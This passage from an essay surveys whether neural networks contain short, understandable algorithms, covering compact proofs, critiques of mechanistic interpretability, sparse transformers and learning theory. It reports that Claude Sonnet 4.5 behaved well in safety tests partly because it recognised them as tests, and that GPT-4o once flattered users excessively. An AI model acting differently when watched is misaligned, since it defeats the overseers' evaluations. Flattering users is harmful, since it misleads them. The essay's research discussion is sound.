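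Chughtai and colleagues supported the explanation with the same kinds of evidence used in the study of modular addition. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they kept only that part, the loss on new questions fell by 70%, and removing the remaining 15% of the variation didn't change the loss.

Stander and colleagues gave a different account of the same sort of network. They say it sorts rearrangements into groups, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and works out the answer from the groups. Then a team that included Gross, Jaburi and Wilson Wu proposed a third account, which combines elements of both, and tried to turn all three into compact proofs. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every question. They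 couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts.

The earlier accounts could still be true, since an explanation can describe the main pattern correctly and leave out a detail that a proof needs, such as how ordinary neurons multiply matrices. The proofs revealed an omission that the high percentages had not. But for more than half of the networks, the better account gave no 95% guarantee, and a failed proof doesn't show whether those networks work differently or just have larger errors.

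### Accurate but opaque, or clear but incomplete

People may not understand an explanation even if it scores well on a measure of completeness. The calculation for random networks follows causes from layer to layer and makes testable predictions, so it arguably meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four requirements as well as ARC's. But a person who reads it learns only a long list of averages and correlations. ARC accepts this, and wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use its explanations. It expects that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. Hilton's post describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

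An opaque explanation would be enough for someone who only needs to know how often a system will fail, but useless to a mathematician who wants to learn a new method from a network. It also wouldn't satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hope that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, though they admit this is a conjecture.

A good estimate of a network's performance may not identify its algorithm. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both imply 100% accuracy on modular addition, so accuracy doesn't show which one a network runs. An explanation would also have to support other predictions, such as what happens when someone removes all but one of the circles. ARC's demand for good answers to many questions partly meets this requirement, provided that some of the questions are about damaged or altered networks.

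An explanation can also be clear but incomplete, which is the more familiar failure. The account of five neurons in the 432-weight network is correct about those neurons and easy to check by hand, but it doesn't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time. Labels for neurons in a language model have the same weakness on a much larger scale.

Marr's test was whether a finding would let someone program a computer to do the same job. ARC's analysis passes this test for all three networks, because it led to a hand-built version of each that is more accurate than the original. For the largest, ARC built a network that keeps track of the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to any of those 22. The trained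 network may therefore be running a different algorithm from the one ARC built.

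## What if there is no short algorithm to find?

ARC couldn't explain most of a network with only 432 weights. Perhaps nobody has found the right description yet, or perhaps no short description exists because the network's answers depend on many details that can't be reduced to anything simpler.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important about how an intelligent system behaves, as long as the system falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak version is that, under the same condition, people can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class, and they acknowledge that they offer no arguments for either version. But they think that if someone makes a convincing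 case against the weak version, researchers should consider working on something else.

### Why a network might be understandable

Their paper does contain the material for an argument that a network that generalises should contain something shorter than a list of its training examples. A network generalises when it gives right answers to inputs it never saw in training, which it can do only if the inputs share some regularity. A regularity also lets someone replace a long record with a shorter description. Random labels have no regularity, so a network can memorise them but can't generalise from them. Grokking fits this account. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity typically falls as it stops relying on memorised answers and begins to generalise.

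We can't tell from the argument how much shorter the description would be. A terabyte of weights compressed to a tenth of its size would still be as long as about 100,000 long novels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw an analogy with computers, following the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with enough time, notes and good tools could similarly understand any system in the same class as themselves. But a person with enough time can do every multiplication in a network by hand, and would learn little about how it works. The analogy is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that people can understand any such system as well as calculate what it does.

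### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to explain them part by part. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that fits in a person's head, ideally about a paragraph. If such a paragraph existed, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

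A network's size is an unreliable guide to the length of its algorithm, though. The network that learned addition mod 113 has 512 feed-forward neurons, but it runs a three-step method to compute what one line of Python can. Training may need capacity that the finished method doesn't. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also very strict, since nobody expects to explain an operating system in one. Still, unlike modular addition, spotting pedestrians is a task for which people have never had a short program.

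Their argument about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation describes what a system generally does and leaves out the unusual cases, which are often where a system does something dangerous. But the same argument counts against the approach they prefer, which is to look for patterns across many neurons that track something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. A pattern that tracks honesty on most texts is also a summary, and it could fail on the same unusual cases.

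Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay was published in May 2025, before later successes such as finding the 28 neurons that help Llama add months. Those neurons account for only one layer's part in the answer, though.

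### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* why some tasks may have no short algorithm. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Books of advice help, but any small set of rules leaves out others that would greatly improve a player's game.

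Lillicrap and Kording expect most of what people do to be more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know about tens of thousands of kinds of object. A network that matches people has to store such facts. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote their paper, researchers couldn't readily compress networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a reader couldn't make sense of even the compressed versions.

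They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the architecture, objective and learning rule that people chose. These fit in a few pages of code, and knowing them lets an engineer build a network for a new task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn.

This is real understanding, but it doesn't explain how a particular trained network computes its answers. Two networks trained with the same code on the same additions can end up using different frequencies, so an engineer can't tell from the code which frequencies to remove to break one of them. Nor can an engineer who knows exactly how a developer trained a chatbot tell from this why it says 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

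The two critiques also conflict. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study networks from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this works for brains doing complicated tasks. Temperature can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. If neurons in a network are like this, a top-down summary will also leave out much of what makes the network work.

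### When a long program counts as understood

Some researchers found that models doing arithmetic used a "bag of heuristics", adding up the outputs of many simple rules. This is an algorithm in a weak sense, but the same description fits every bag of heuristics, whatever its rules are, so most of the explanation has to come from the rules.

A long list of rules can be easy to understand. One sentence can describe all ten rules of the form "support answers that end in 5", one for each final digit. No general rule produces the past tenses "went" and "bought", but a program that looks them up in a table is still easy to follow, because we can read each entry on its own. A list is harder to understand when its rules affect one another. With 1,500 rules, we would have more than a million pairs to check, as well as larger groups.

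Lillicrap and Kording said a useful description of trained networks would be a language in which people could write a powerful network without training it. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had AI agents set the weights of small transformers and forbade any training.

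The agents did very well on 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication. Every network that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for these tasks answered all 2,000 new test questions correctly, and the smallest accurate ones had a median of 166 weights. To find the largest number that divides two others, the agent used the subtraction version of Euclid's method. The network carries it out with one block of three units, repeated 1,000 times. The computation is long (999 and 1 need all 1,000 repeats), but the network is easy to understand.

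The agents did much worse on language. Their best network for judging whether a film review is favourable is respectable but crude. It looks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns, counts positive ones as negative when they follow a word like "not", and adds up the results. When judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agents' networks did worse than they would have by always giving the more common answer. These results support Lillicrap and Kording's view that language doesn't reduce to a short program, though a better programmer might do better.

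Mehta and colleagues also tested whether their networks were understandable. One AI session described each network in at most 200 words, and another rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt networks for the 13 algorithmic tasks were perfect, and those for language lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. Two hundred words can't list 1,515 word patterns, so the second session must have supplied many from its own knowledge of English. A short description can be enough for a long program if the reader already knows most of what the program contains. This is more encouraging for language models, which learn largely from human writing, than for networks that predict how proteins fold.

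### Should researchers keep trying?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the view that interpretability is impossible. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. If current methods fail, he sees that as a reason to look for better ones. He also recalls that many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

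This is a good reason to keep looking, but not to expect a short algorithm. People designed the architecture, but training found the weights. A table of random numbers is also closed and deterministic, yet it has no short explanation. Biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of a single cell, so their example supports partial understanding better than complete reverse engineering.

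Potts concedes that interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions and, as far as the public knows, didn't need to find a circuit to do so.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave similar reasons in December 2025 for no longer aiming at complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's disappointment with progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still lose information, with no sign that this will change. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate. Models also now work through long chains of text and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. The team wants its work to be useful within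 about ten years, and thinks partial understanding is often enough.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't know how the model recognised a test or how it decided what to do in response. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might also represent ideas about misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused some of the 8%, but the team doubts that this happened.

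The team suspects that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a "long tail" of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. This fits the evidence from arithmetic, where researchers have found a clear intermediate sum but can't replace the whole calculation with formulas. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained if it can limit the harm they do. But if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about exceptions, the most dangerous behaviour may come from those heuristics.

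Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. Someone who knows why a fix to a program works has a better chance of telling when it will fail than someone who just changed settings until the program worked. He admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the benefits would justify the risk.

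One commenter on Gao's essay replied that his goal is impossible, because the world is very detailed, a model learns much of that detail, and a person can't keep it all in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't avoid the problem, because we would also have to show that nothing else in the model changes the answer. If Gao would settle for a good but uncertain answer, the commenter saw little difference between his goal and the pragmatic one.

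The two sides would accept different evidence. The DeepMind team wants methods to succeed at tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would perform better than simpler ones on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The team should change its mind if a method based on detailed reverse engineering beats simple methods at such tasks.

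Gao would measure the explanations themselves. For example, researchers could replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and check whether the model still performs well, or they could use causal scrubbing. Since current methods all score zero on the strictest tests, any improvement would support his view. He doesn't say how long the scores would have to stay at zero before he gave up.

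### A theory of how training produces mechanisms

Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning has grown into a research programme, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call "learning mechanics" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. It aims to predict broad features of training and its results mathematically, without describing every weight.

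It already has some practical successes. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value used to change with the size of the network. Theorists worked out how to adjust for size, so developers can now find a good value on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. Some regularities still need explaining. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This suggests that much of what they learn comes from the data rather than the design, but it doesn't show that they follow the same steps.

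Simon and colleagues hope this theory will explain why certain mechanisms form, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. Theorists have already begun to study why networks learn waves when they do modular addition. Simon and colleagues don't expect the theory to explain what a neuron means. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people use neural networks to do it.

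One of Simon and colleagues' open questions bears directly on Explanatory Optimism. They ask whether training minimises some measure of complexity, and if so, which one. The measure could be the length of the shortest program, the size of the smallest circuit, or the total size of the weights. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in special cases.

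A positive answer would be the best argument yet that networks contain short algorithms. Those algorithms might still not be simple for people. Adding mod 113 with cosines on five circles may well be simpler for a network to learn than subtracting 113 when the total reaches 113 or more, but it is much harder to explain to a child.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to change training so that networks have to use simpler algorithms. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer's tables to zero, and they gradually kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

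They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Python allows single or double marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. For one network, the entire circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
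2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This explanation gives the intermediate values, where they are and how the network uses them. The researchers replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average, and the network still did the task. When they removed only the circuit, the network did badly.

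A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the cutoff is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
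| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Longer list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that the network would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on them too. This is some evidence that ordinary networks use a similar average, but networks using other methods could also fail on long lists, so finding out would take interventions.

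For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and easier to read, but it makes predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and make better predictions, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These networks are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Predictions may get worse because some of what ordinary networks do has no short circuit, or just because good sparse networks are hard to find by training.

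When the researchers took an ordinary network that predicted text as well as the sparse one and cut it down to the parts needed for each task, its circuits were about 16 times as large as the sparse network's. So a network can use a much longer method than a task requires, and failing to find a short algorithm in one network doesn't show that the task has none. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

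The successes may not be typical even of the sparse networks. Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they explained partly because they looked simple, and each still took about a day's work. Gao says that neurons picked at random from the whole network are usually much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

The researchers have begun training sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the two sets of activations, so that a readable sparse network can stand in for an ordinary one. The early results are promising. But the translators are trained too, so researchers would have to check that the steps they find in the sparse network also occur in the ordinary one.

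### Starting from a known algorithm

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) put an algorithm in at the start instead of searching for one. They work with photographs of textures. The scattering transform, a known method, measures how strongly an image matches small wave patterns of different widths and directions, drops the signs of the measurements, repeats both steps on the results, and averages over the image. Corduroy, for example, gives a high value for stripes in one direction, while gravel gives similar values in every direction.

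The researchers set a network's weights so that it carried out this method exactly, then trained it on real photographs. Ordinary training could move the weights so far that the original explanation no longer applied. They therefore added a penalty of

λ × (distance from the starting weights)²,

where a larger λ keeps the network closer to the known algorithm.

With very few training photographs, this network was more accurate than both the same design started from random weights and the unchanged scattering transform. It was also more accurate than a design that kept the wave patterns fixed and trained additional layers. But on photographs of materials, which look least like pure textures, the design with fixed wave patterns was more accurate once there was more training data.

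Zhang and colleagues say that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation, and report that its filters still look like small waves. This is reasonable evidence about the filters, but small changes to many weights could together add a step that the original algorithm doesn't contain. Interchange interventions could test for this, and they would be easier than usual because the researchers know what the activations stood for at the start.

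The study shows that, for textures, a good network can be close to an algorithm people already understood. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same algorithm. For most of what a language model does, nobody has an algorithm to start from.
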